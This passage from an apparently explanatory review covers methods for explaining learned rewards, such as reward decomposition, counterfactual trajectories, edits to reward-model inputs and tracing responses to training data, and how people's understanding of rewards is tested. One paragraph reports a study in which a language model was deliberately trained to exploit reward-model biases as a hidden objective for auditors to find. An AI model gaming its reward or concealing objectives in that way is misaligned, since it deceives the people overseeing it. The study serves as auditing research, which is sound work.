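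The results also don't show that people learned the weights. The basic Pac-Man reward was 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. An agent trained on it concentrated on normal pills because the maze is full of them, so its longest bar could belong to the component with the lowest reward per item. A viewer who read that bar as a weight would wrongly conclude that normal pills have the highest reward, though they would be right about what the agent spends its time on.

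Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues had criticised. They say that the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making, which is right in the sense that an HRA agent chooses its actions by the sum of these numbers. But the numbers may include reward that the agent will never collect, like the gold on the grid, so the bars are a poor guide to what will happen next.

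Participants did not seem to notice how much the bars had helped them. For the cars, all four groups reported about the same confidence and satisfaction. For Pac-Man, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars answered fewer questions correctly than people who saw bars, but gave about the same ratings.

### Where the components come from

In all these studies, a designer had already divided the reward into parts with readable names. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, observed that existing methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment to do this or found the parts automatically but lost some performance. Parts found automatically, like automatic groupings of features, have no names, so a viewer would learn little from the bars.

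*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to split a reward function that exists as computer code. One model rewrites the code so that it returns each part of the reward separately, and another checks the result. The system then simulates the agent's future to calculate the values shown by the bars. A user can ask about the agent in ordinary language, and the system selects a suitable kind of explanation. With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples, it selected the right kind for 97.5% of 90 test questions.

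The test agent controlled two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. The bars showed that the agent first reduced the error in one tank and then worked on both. The 97.5% figure applies only to the choice of explanation. Kim, Chen and colleagues did not report how often the rewritten reward code was correct, or whether people understood the agent better. The parts of the rewritten reward must add up to the original reward in every state, which is easy to check. This check would catch a missing penalty, but not a part with a misleading name.

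A neural reward model has no such code to rewrite. Someone must first find readable features in it, using the methods described earlier, and any doubt about whether those features are labeled correctly also applies to the bars.

### When the reward arrives

A reward bar also doesn't show when the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery on map A is worth 7.3 by the short route, which delivers on the fourth step, and 5.3 by the way round, which delivers on the seventh. The difference explanation would now list delivery as a reason against going round. A viewer might think the robot risked failing to deliver, when it would only deliver later.

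Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time step instead. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26. Split by time, they become:

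- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

The viewer can see that the drone flies down because the coins come sooner. Towers and colleagues changed existing Atari agents' networks to predict such lists, and the retrained agents played nearly as well as before.

The two splits can also be combined. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) predict the probability of each kind of event at each future step. Multiplying each probability by the reward for that event splits the expected reward by both event and time. Their method can learn these predictions for an agent that is already trained, and for both the actions it takes and those it rejects.

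Ruggeri and colleagues tried the method on a simulated taxi that earns 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off. It loses 1 for each move and 100 if it runs out of fuel, and traffic sometimes makes it waste fuel without moving. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10, but also a possible loss at step 10 because traffic might use up the fuel. With 9 units, the taxi would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger from about step 18. They point out that a designer who saw this might raise the penalty for running out, so that the taxi would refuel in both cases.

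They did not test the charts on people, but they compared the predictions with exact values, which they could calculate because the taxi's world is small. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they conclude that the explanations are trustworthy. But some predictions were much less accurate. Depending on the event, the worst error in a predicted probability was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the taxi would take, and between about 0.2 and 0.8 for actions it would reject.

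An explanation of one decision is only as accurate as the predictions for that decision, and comparing the chosen action with a rejected one relies on the predictions with the largest errors. Anyone with a simulator can check an important case by running the agent many times from each of the two actions and counting the outcomes.

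## Explaining a learned reward by contrasting examples

An explainer can use reward bars only if the reward function can be split into named parts. If the explainer can run a neural reward model but not split it, they can still show people two pieces of behaviour and the reward for each. Suppose two routes to the same door both take six steps, but one crosses a mud square. The dry route has a total reward of 4 and the muddy one has a total of 1. Nothing else differs, so a viewer can conclude that a mud square lowers the reward by 3 points.

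For a linear reward function, the difference between two runs is

R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) = w · (φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂))

Whatever the runs have in common cancels out. An unscored choice gives the viewer only an inequality, while two scored runs give an equation.

Contrasting examples can come from any source, including a random search or a person at a keyboard, whereas Sanneman and Shah's policy-based techniques show the behaviour a reward leads to. Contrasting examples therefore extend the policy-based family beyond its 2021 definition. One advantage is that a badly trained agent does less harm. The robot that drove through the mud on map A misled viewers who took its run for the best available. The same run would be informative if it were shown with its score of 0, next to the route around the mud with its score of 3.

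### Counterfactual trajectories

Wehner and colleagues explain a learned reward by comparing the rewards it gives to different behaviour. The viewer sees part of a trained agent's run and an alternative that starts in the same state but continues with other actions, each with its average reward per step. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and a car that swerves gets +2. They alter stretches of behaviour instead of single states because a single state can fail to show a plan that takes several steps, and an altered state might be impossible to reach.

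An algorithm scores each possible pair on six criteria. In the table, R is the average reward, o is the original and c is the counterfactual.

| Criterion | What the algorithm prefers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward, \|R(o) − R(c)\| | 0.982 |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surrounding objects in both runs | 0.98 |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those of earlier pairs | 0.576 |
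| State importance | A starting state where the agent's policy has low entropy | 0.528 |
| Realisticness | A high value of R(c) − R(o), since a trained agent would tend to earn more | 0.303 |
| Sparsity | A small total length, len(o) + len(c) | 0.851 |

The algorithm rescales each criterion to between 0 and 1 and adds them up using these weights, which worked best for training the test network out of 30 random sets. Validity and realisticness conflict whenever the counterfactual has a lower reward than the original, which is often the case if the agent is well trained.

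The best of their search methods adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves:

1. Take a state from the original run as the starting point.
2. Pick a promising sequence of actions from those tried so far and extend it by one action.
3. Continue with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step.
4. Cut the original to the same length, score the pair, and use the score to update the estimated value of the actions that led to it.
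5. After ten repetitions, commit to the action with the highest estimate, and go on until the counterfactual ends.
6. Do this for every state in the original run and keep the best pair.

A simpler method makes three deviations from the original and then continues with the trained policy. Wehner and colleagues compared both methods with random pairs in a grid world where a player rescues people from a burning building. The reward function came from inverse reinforcement learning on 1,000 demonstrations.

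| Method | Average quality | Average length in steps | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search | 1.44 | 2.76 | 14.86 |
| Deviate and continue | 1.32 | 4.96 | 5.46 |
| Random | 1.1 | 7.41 | 0.04 |

The test used a small neural network instead of people. The network trained on 800 pairs to predict the average reward of each run and the difference between the two. The experimenters then compared its predictions with the real rewards on 600 unseen pairs from all three methods. Networks trained on the Monte Carlo pairs did best, those trained on pairs from the simpler method did significantly worse (p < 0.001), and those trained on random pairs did much worse. Among the criteria, the weight on validity correlated most strongly with how much the network learned.

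The correlations between predicted and real rewards were no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in the rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest several causes, including noise in the learned reward, which often differed between situations that looked alike.

The network also had advantages that a viewer would lack. It received 800 pairs, more than most people would watch. It was also given 46 hand-made features of each run, such as the time spent using an item, so it did not have to identify what might matter. It could also handle many features at once, which may be why sparsity helped it so little. Wehner and colleagues expect people to need different weights on the criteria.

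Another weakness of the correlation is that it ignores any constant added to the reward of every step. Adding 1 per step to the delivery robot's reward would cancel its step penalty. On map B the robot would then go round the mud, for 10 points instead of 7. A network that had learned this wrong reward would still have a perfect correlation. The constant is harmless only when all runs have the same length.

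### Editing a response one attribute at a time

For a language reward model, the two pieces of behaviour are two responses to the same prompt. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts with a pair of responses and the reward model's preference between them. GPT-4o then edits each response along 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, it picks out the relevant words and then rewrites the response around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better.

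An edited answer is a counterfactual if the edit reverses the reward model's preference, and a semifactual if the preference stays the same. In one example, a student asks for advice about school exams. When GPT-4o makes the preferred answer vaguer, its score drops but stays above the other answer's. When GPT-4o makes it encourage cheating, its score falls below the other answer's. For this pair, vagueness therefore affects the preference less than encouraging cheating does.

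Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of comparisons from a dataset about harmlessness, 80% from one about helpfulness, and 33% from a third with much longer responses. Random rewriting by GPT-4o and an older editing tool succeeded in at most 26% of comparisons, mainly because they rarely improved a rejected response enough for it to win.

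Jiang and colleagues describe a model's overall behaviour by counting how often editing each attribute reverses its preference. Only one of the three models had trained on the harmlessness data. When GPT-4o made preferred answers from that dataset worse, this model's preference reversed most often for edits to harmlessness, avoiding the question, sensitive information and neutrality. Its ranking of the attributes correlated at only 0.16 and 0.10 with the rankings of the other two models, which correlated at 0.68 with each other. This is encouraging evidence for the method, because it detected a known difference in training.

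The frequency of reversals depends on how close the two scores are, as well as on the attribute's weight. An extra mud square always lowers the delivery robot's score by 3 points. Adding one to the short route on map B would reverse the preference because that route leads by only 1 point, but it would not if the lead were 5 points. An attribute can therefore look more important in a dataset of close pairs. The change in score is more informative, and Jiang and colleagues use it to find typical examples.

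One of these examples shows two models making the same choice for different reasons. Both preferred a response that withheld information about the owner of a phone number over one that tried to find it. The model without harmlessness training reversed its preference after edits to any of five attributes, including politeness and assertiveness, while the model with this training reversed it only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness. A test that counted correct choices would not have shown this difference.

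The edits can also reveal unexpected faults. GPT-4o had inserted "the hell" into a response that avoided a question about betting on dog fights, and the score went up. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 similar cases. The three small models preferred the ruder version in 51% to 75% of them. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%, with the 15% coming from the Skywork model whose internals Nadaf examined. The Skywork model also gave a higher score to a version of the dog-fight answer that claimed to be able to help with harmful activities.

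### Scoring every one-token answer

Edited responses test only the attributes that someone chose beforehand. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing attributes by scoring every possible one-token answer. A token is a unit of text in a model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. They used ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on its vocabulary.

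The models' scores differed a good deal, even between models from the same developer. One 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and "felicity" and its lowest mainly to slurs and words for violence. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared too often in rejected answers during training.

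A token can score low because it stands for something bad or because it is a bad answer. Christian and colleagues therefore also asked for the worst thing ever. If the scores measured only how good something is, the ranking should have reversed. Instead, many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored high on both. In a search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring results for both questions. This suggests that the model penalised any mention of the group, which a single question could not have shown.

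They also compared the models with people, using a website where 12,515 users had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts. Each model's rank correlation with the users was between 0.22 and 0.39, while the models' average correlation with each other was 0.55. Out of more than 7,000 items, the users ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" ranked about 203rd with the users and 6,591st with the models. The users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to either factor.

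Christian and colleagues also found that more common words tended to score higher, which they compare to people's liking for familiar things. This finding is less secure, because positive words are also more common in English. For "best thing ever", the effect was significant in all ten models, but in only two once the analysis took account of how positive each word was. For "worst thing ever", it remained significant in eight.

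One-token answers are also much shorter than the full responses that reward models normally score. Scoring every possible longer answer would take too much computing, so Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a three-token answer built around "LIFE" scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. Many of the highest-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical strings with emojis, which shows that the search can find answers the reward model scores highly even if no ordinary language model would write them.

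### Tracing a response to training comparisons

The examples can also come from the data the reward was learned from. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) take an unsatisfactory response and look for the training comparisons that led the reward model to score it highly. Each comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

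As features, they use φ, the activations just before the reward weights. They represent each comparison by the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and look for nearby comparisons whose weighted average equals the features of the response in question:

φ(response) = ω₁ × difference 1 + ω₂ × difference 2 + …

The ω values are at least 0 and add up to 1. The last step of the reward model is linear, so the same average gives the reward of the response. The algorithm adds the comparisons one at a time, nearest first, until such an average exists.

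In one example, someone wants to look professional for an interview at a coffee shop, and the language model suggests leggings or jeans. One of the comparisons the algorithm found came from a conversation about comfortable, casual trousers, where the annotator had preferred an answer recommending leggings. That preference was reasonable there but misleading for an interview.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarisation with language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They classed as unsatisfactory 24% to 29% of the responses to their 500 validation prompts. In the cases they report in full, the algorithm traced these responses to 2.2% to 2.4% of the reward model's training comparisons. They then made the reward model unlearn those comparisons and trained the language model further on the prompts that had produced unsatisfactory responses. On these prompts, the new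 responses beat the old ones 69% to 81% of the time, according to GPT-4 and other reward models.

They take this as evidence that the explanations are correct. The evidence would be stronger if they had also unlearned the same number of random comparisons, since extra training on the failed prompts may have caused some of the improvement.

The method also cannot explain the reward for a feature that every response shares. It matches the features of one response to an average of differences between pairs of responses, and a shared feature cancels out of those differences. If every run of the delivery robot ends in a delivery, no such average can equal the features of a single run, and the 10 points for delivery would be unexplained. Liu and colleagues handle such cases by replacing the features with the nearest values that an average can equal. The comparisons then explain the reward of that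 substitute, which may differ from the reward of the actual response.

### Reading the reward from a trained language model

So far the scores have come from a reward model. If an auditor has only the language model trained on it, the evidence is again a policy, in this case a rule for choosing the next piece of text. Liu and colleagues reason that if the trained model gives a response, the reward model must have scored it highly. This is often true, but the response may also come from training that preceded the reward training.

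The usual training method gives the language model reward for its responses but penalises it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If π₀ is the model before this training and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where x is the prompt and y is the response. Suppose that before training a model answers a question plainly 90% of the time and flatters the user 10% of the time. The reward model gives the flattering answer 1 point more, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by e, or about 2.7, so the model now flatters 23% of the time. Someone who saw only the trained model would conclude that the reward model preferred plain answers.

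The comparison with the earlier model gives the right result:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β × [log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x))]

This could explain a problem Christian and colleagues had when they first tried to read values from the probabilities that fine-tuned language models gave to each token. The models favoured common words such as "The" and "A", but they probably gave these words high probabilities before the reward training too. Dividing by the earlier probabilities would remove this influence, though it requires access to the earlier model.

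The formula also shows why some of a reward model's preferences may never appear in the language model. If the earlier model would produce a strange string once in a billion responses, an extra 10 points with β = 1 would raise the rate to about once in 45,000. An auditor who sampled a thousand responses would almost certainly miss the string, but a search of the reward model could find it.

All this assumes that training reached the best policy, but trained policies can diverge from their reward, as the *CoinRun* agents did. For some language models, however, there is no alternative, because direct preference optimisation trains them on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is only implicit in how training changes the model's probabilities. Christian and colleagues consider the loss of a reward model that people can inspect a drawback of this method.

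*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models. Such a model is a useful test because researchers can check an auditor's conclusions against the biases they put in. But a model deliberately trained to exploit biases may show them more clearly than one that picked them up during ordinary training, so an auditor who finds them in the first model might still miss them in the second.

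### Which difference changed the score

A pair of examples shows that the score changed, but the reader still has to guess which feature changed it. Someone who sees the swerving car lose 2 points might think the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. In the comparison about casual trousers, the preferred answer recommended leggings, but it was also longer and more enthusiastic than the rejected one. Any of these properties might explain the comparison's influence on the interview advice.

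More examples solve the problem if the reader knows the features, as when three scored runs determined all the delivery robot's weights. But nobody has a complete list of a text's features, and it is hard to change only one. When GPT-4o rewrites a cautious answer to be more harmful, the answer may also become more direct and detailed. GPT-4o's writing style may affect the score as well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of reward-model biases such as length and vagueness, includes responses that GPT-4o rewrote twice. If the second rewrite undoes a change in length, for example, the two rewrites can be compared with each other, and both have GPT-4o's style.

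*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that proposes reasons for a difference in score and then tests them. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the reason passes counterfactual tests in both directions and the reward model disagrees with a clear human preference. To test for a length preference, for example, one could shorten the higher-scoring response and lengthen the lower-scoring one. A reason that only sounded plausible would often fail such a test, but a feature that always changed along with length could still pass.

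Requiring human disagreement filters out features that people also value, but it hides any bias that happens to favour the better response in the sampled pairs. *RewardExplainer* starts from only 50 pairs for each reward model, so a bias that affects one pair in a hundred has about a 60% chance of appearing in none of them.

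## Experiments comparing the two families

Lists of weights and recordings of behaviour leave out different things, so it isn't obvious which will teach people more about a reward. Experiments can compare the two, but the result depends on how the experimenters test understanding. For example, someone may know that the delivery robot's reward gives more weight to a mud square than to a step and still draw the wrong route on map B.

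### Four tests of reward understanding

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed four ways to test what a person has learned about a reward. The table gives a score for each. They proposed the score for best demonstration, and the other scores are the simplest that fit the test.

| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes in their own words what the robot values | Correct points made / points in a full answer |
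| Feature selection | Picks the reward's features from a longer list | Features in both the answer and the reward / features in either |
| Preference questions | Says which of two routes the robot would prefer | Correct answers / questions |
| Best demonstration | Draws the route they think is best | R(drawn route) / R(best route) |

Suppose people select features from a list of deliveries, mud squares, steps, battery level and weather. A person who picks deliveries, mud and weather scores 0.5, because two of the four features that appear in either the answer or the reward appear in both. Dividing by the number of features in either set penalises people who tick everything. Ticking all five would score 0.6 here, but ticking everything on a list of 20 would score much less.

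Free response and feature selection are about the features, while preference questions and best demonstration are about behaviour. Free response gives no hints, but somebody has to mark the answers. Preference questions are easy to mark, but people who guess get half of them right. Best demonstration is the only test that requires people to plan a whole route, so it can underrate someone who knows the weights but plans badly. A preference question with both routes drawn requires less planning, because people only have to count squares and add up.

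### Why the worst route matters

Map B has only two routes, and a person who goes around the mud picks the wrong one, earning 2 out of a possible 3. The 2021 formula still gives this answer a score of 2/3, or 0.67, which looks fairly good.

Sanneman and colleagues used a different formula in 2024, which also takes the worst route into account:

score = 1 − [R(best) − R(drawn)] / [R(best) − R(worst)]

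The best route now scores 1 and the worst scores 0. On map B, the way round is the worst route, so it scores 1 − (3 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 0. The table shows what happens when a person picks the wrong route in four situations. It includes map B with the potential-based shaping described earlier, and map D, where a muddy short route totals −15 and a dry detour totals 0. Regret is the reward lost by not taking the best route.

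| Situation | Best route | Wrong route | 2021 score | 2024 score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Map B | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Map B with shaping | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0 | 1 |
| Map D | 0 | −15 | Undefined | 0 | 15 |

On map B, shaping adds 8 points to both routes. This doesn't change which route is better, but it raises the 2021 score for the same mistake from 0.67 to 0.91. On map D, the 2021 formula divides by zero. When totals are negative, it can score a worse answer above a better one. If the best route were worth −1 and the person drew one worth −2, they would score 2, while a perfect answer would score 1. The 2024 formula avoids these problems because adding a constant to every route's total, or multiplying every total by a positive number, doesn't change the score.

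The 2024 formula also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which routes count. If the tester also allows routes on which the robot wanders until a time limit without delivering, and the worst of these totals −17, the way round on map B would score 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Sanneman and colleagues assume that the tester can calculate the worst route when the task has a fixed length, but on a large map that route may be so bad that every sensible answer scores close to 1.

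In Sanneman and colleagues' grid experiments, the heat map gave people very little information at a distortion of 0.25, near the top of the tested range, yet the fitted model still predicts a best-demonstration score of about 0.47 there. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a person half understands the reward. Comparing explanations is safer than interpreting a single score, and a group that receives no explanation shows how well people can score through common sense and luck.

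### Feature alignment and policy alignment

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined whether different tests measure the same kind of understanding. A tester can't directly observe the weights a person has in mind, so the tester has to infer them from the person's answers. Sanneman's thesis proposes four measures for this purpose and describes an experiment that applied factor analysis to people's scores on them.

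Factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together from person to person, found two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar the person's choice of behaviour is to the agent's. If understanding a reward were a single ability, people who did well on one measure would tend to do well on all of them, and one component would account for most of the pattern.

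Four measures provide limited support for two components. If each measure entered the analysis as a single score, each component would rest on about two measures, below the common rule of thumb of at least three. The division is still easy to believe because simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion.

To see this, take one measure from each component, as Sanneman and colleagues did in 2024. For policy alignment they used best demonstration. For feature alignment they used feature ranking, in which people put the features in order of importance. The score compares every pair of features:

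score = pairs ordered the same way in both rankings / pairs that appear in either ranking

For the delivery robot, the true order by size of weight is delivery, mud, step, which makes three pairs. Someone who swaps mud and step gets two of the pairs right. Together, the two rankings contain four different pairwise orderings, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

The table shows three imaginary people with different beliefs about the delivery robot's weights, who all know that it has to make the delivery.

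| Believed weights (delivery, mud, step) | Feature ranking | Best demonstration, map A | Best demonstration, map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −1.2, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, −5, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, −3, −1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The people in the top two rows rank the features correctly, but each draws one wrong route because their mud penalty is outside the range of 1.5 to 4 steps. The person in the bottom row badly underestimates the value of a delivery but still draws both routes correctly, because every route ends in a delivery.

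Feature ranking also depends on units. If the designer counted steps in blocks of five, each block would have a weight of −5 and would rank above mud, but the robot's behavior would not change. And if "importance" means the size of a weight regardless of its sign, someone who thought mud had a positive weight could still get full marks.

The two scores are not on a common scale. When the heat map has no error, the 2024 models for the grids predict 1.02 for best demonstration but 0.35 for feature ranking. Under the feature-ranking formula, a person who orders the features at random gets about half the pairs right and scores about a third. People who had an exact map may have scored near that level because their answers covered only some of the pairs in the true ranking, which would hold the score down even if every pair they gave was right. The 0.35 therefore does not show that they could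 barely rank the squares.

Best demonstration can also miss mistakes, because it records only the person's first choice. Suppose map B includes the dry courtyard, so the robot can choose between the courtyard (5 points), the mud (3) and the way round (2). Someone who believes that the penalty for mud is 5 draws the route through the courtyard and scores 1. Their mistake would show only if they had to rank all three routes, because they would put the way round above the mud.

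Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that uses the whole ranking, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is based on Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + T₁)(P + Q + T₂)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ count the pairs tied in only one of the two rankings. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On map B with the courtyard, the person agrees with the robot about two pairs and disagrees about one, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

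Muslimani and colleagues designed the coefficient to assess whether a reward function captures the preferences of the person it is meant to serve. It also works for two reward functions, so a tester could compare the agent's reward with the one a person believes it has. Sanneman and Shah's measures can likewise show either how well an agent has learned a person's reward or how well a person has understood the agent's, but only the second use tests an explanation.

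### What the 2021 hypotheses predicted

Sanneman and Shah predicted that feature-based explanations would do better in simple domains and policy-based ones in complex domains. Their prediction covered four kinds of complexity, which make the two families harder to use in different ways, as the table shows for the delivery robot.

| Kind of complexity | Example | Effect on a list of weights | Effect on demonstrations |
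|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Ten kinds of ground instead of one | One more line per feature | More weights to infer from each run |
| Interpretability | "Sensor 14" instead of "mud" | The reader can't use the line | The viewer sees the route, but not the reason for it |
| Size of environment | A city instead of two routes | Same list, but more routes to compare | A few runs cover less of the behaviour |
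| Kind of environment | Open ground instead of squares | Same list, but planning by hand gets harder | The planning is already done |

The prediction makes good sense for the kind of environment, some sense for its size and for features that nobody can read, and less for the number of features. Maps A and B were enough to bound the ratio between two penalties from above and below. To bound all the ratios among ten penalties in both directions, a viewer needs at least ten informative choices and has to combine ten inequalities. Adding features to a list of weights only makes it longer, and the reader can still look up the relevant weight.

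### The 2022 comparison

Sanneman and Shah tested the techniques on people in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*. They ran a set of experiments with a broad range of explanations, applied several tests of reward understanding, and varied complexity through the number of features. The study's abstract gives the direction of the results without figures:

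- With more features, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload.
- Direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity.
- Full or nearly full information went with a higher workload.
- Apart from direct information, abstractions supported understanding best. In the most complex settings, they also went with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

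These results fit Sanneman and Shah's hypothesis for simple domains but not for complex ones, because the policy-based techniques did not overtake the feature-based ones as the number of features grew. Direct information remained effective, and the next best technique was also feature-based, so the practical choice in complex settings was between a full list of feature weights and a shorter one.

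This is the result one would expect from counting inequalities, and it applies to the kind of complexity the study varied. It provides little evidence about a reward with three readable features in a very large environment, where a reader would easily understand the weights but struggle with the planning. The prediction for complex domains could still be right in such cases.

The finding about workload limits the case for stating everything. A designer at a desk can study a list of 20 weights for as long as necessary, but someone working beside a moving robot can't. Sanneman and colleagues review other research on explanations of AI systems and find no general rule. Explanations reduced workload in some studies, because they gave people information they needed, but increased it or made little difference in others. Whether an explanation saves effort presumably depends on how much work it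 would take to find the same information without it.

### Tests that resemble the explanation

An explanation that lists weights has an advantage on a test about weights. Suppose one person reads the delivery robot's full reward function and another watches the robot on maps A and B. The reader can copy the order of the weights and score 1 on feature ranking. The viewer can work out that a mud square is worse than a step, but the runs contain no information about the value of a delivery. If the viewer gives only the pair they are sure of, they score 1/3. When both draw routes for the same two maps, the viewer can copy the robot's routes and score 1, while the reader has to count squares and may make a mistake.

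Averaging the two tests gives the reader at least 0.5 and the viewer 0.67, but the average depends on the mix of tests. A study with three questions about features and one about routes would favour the list, while reversing those numbers would favour the recordings. The abstract of the 2022 study reports only one overall result for understanding, so it does not show whether direct information also produced better results on the tests about behaviour.

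Other experiments suggest that results depend on how closely the test matches the explanation. In Sanneman and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the accuracy of a heat map of rewards was more closely related to feature ranking than to the routes people drew. Septon and colleagues asked people which reward component an agent prioritised, a question they could nearly answer by reading the reward bars. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, reward bars seemed to help people describe an agent, but predictions of its next move did not improve. None of these experiments explained both weights and behaviour to the same people and tested their understanding of each.

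In Lee and colleagues' study, the test instead matched the policy-based explanation, since people watched demonstrations and then predicted behaviour. The new environments made copying less useful, but the experimenters had already given participants part of a feature-based explanation by telling them the features. Each robot had three features, one of which penalised every action, so participants only had to work out how these known features traded off. The results can't show how well demonstrations work for someone who doesn't know which features count.

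A fairer experiment would give one group the weights and another the demonstrations, allow them equal time, and test both on features and on behaviour. The behaviour questions should use new maps, because the group that saw demonstrations could answer questions about familiar ones from memory. The experimenters should also take the explanation away before the test. Researchers who study pilots do this with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which they stop a simulation, hide the displays and ask people what was going on. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a similar approach could measure understanding of AI systems, though their own participants could still see the heat map during the test.

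Testing people on weights is sometimes fair, even though it favors explanations that list the weights. A designer who wants to correct the mud penalty needs to know the penalty, while a pedestrian who wants to stay out of the robot's way needs to know where it will go. In the SAFE-AI framework, described in Sanneman's thesis, one first establishes what information a person needs for their role and then looks for an explanation that supplies it. On this view, experimenters should choose a test that suits the person's job, and which family does better may depend on the job.

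### Simultaneous tasks and teams of agents

People often receive an explanation while doing something else, so experiments in Sanneman's thesis varied task complexity and team complexity as well as the number of features. Task complexity was the number of tasks a person had to do while receiving the explanation, and team complexity was the number of agents that shared the required work.

Together, the experiments suggest a tradeoff between giving direct, complete information about the reward and keeping the workload low. Abstractions looked like a promising compromise, but the right one depended on the domain, the context and the user. This agrees with the earlier example, where dividing the ground into soft and hard made the explanation short but bad. The abstractions that did well in 2022 were groupings made by hand, so someone who has no time to design good groups, or doesn't know which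 ones the listener will find natural, may not get the same benefit.

The medium of an explanation may matter as much as its length when people are busy. Sanneman and colleagues mention the multiple resource model, which treats mental capacity as several separate pools. According to this model, a person who is steering a vehicle by sight has little visual attention left for a recording but might still listen to two or three feature weights. If so, a policy-based explanation could fail in a control room because it is a video rather than because it shows behaviour. An experiment would have to present both kinds of explanation in the same medium to separate these causes.

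More surprisingly, people rated scenarios with more agents more positively than scenarios with fewer. The agents divided the same set of tasks among them, so each agent in a larger team had fewer tasks to order. A single robot with six parcels can deliver them in 720 different orders, while each of three robots with two parcels has only two possible orders. Sanneman concludes that simple, separate plans for many agents may be easier to interpret than complex plans for a few.

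This conclusion concerns how people rated the scenarios, and ratings have been a poor guide to understanding in other studies, including Septon and colleagues' experiments and Lee, Simmons and Admoni's work on teaching with tests. The advantage of having more robots might also disappear if their plans depended on one another, for instance because two robots needed the same narrow bridge.

### Naming a feature or showing a run

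The tests so far ask what a person knows. In the value alignment setting, where a robot is still learning the reward, what counts is whether the person then teaches it better. Merker and colleagues made this comparison in 2026 with a real robot arm that carried a mug across a table. Their 12 participants taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order:

1. The robot asked for demonstrations without further information.
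2. The robot first carried out a movement based on the reward it had learned so far, and then asked for demonstrations.
3. The robot named the feature it was uncertain about, and then asked for demonstrations.

Each learned reward had one fault, involving either the distance to people or the distance to the laptop. For each fault, a participant guided the arm by hand through three demonstrations. Merker and colleagues combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, learned a new reward from all of them, and used it to select movements. They then scored those movements by the true reward, on a scale set by the range of possible rewards. The method resembles best demonstration, except that it scores the robot's choice.

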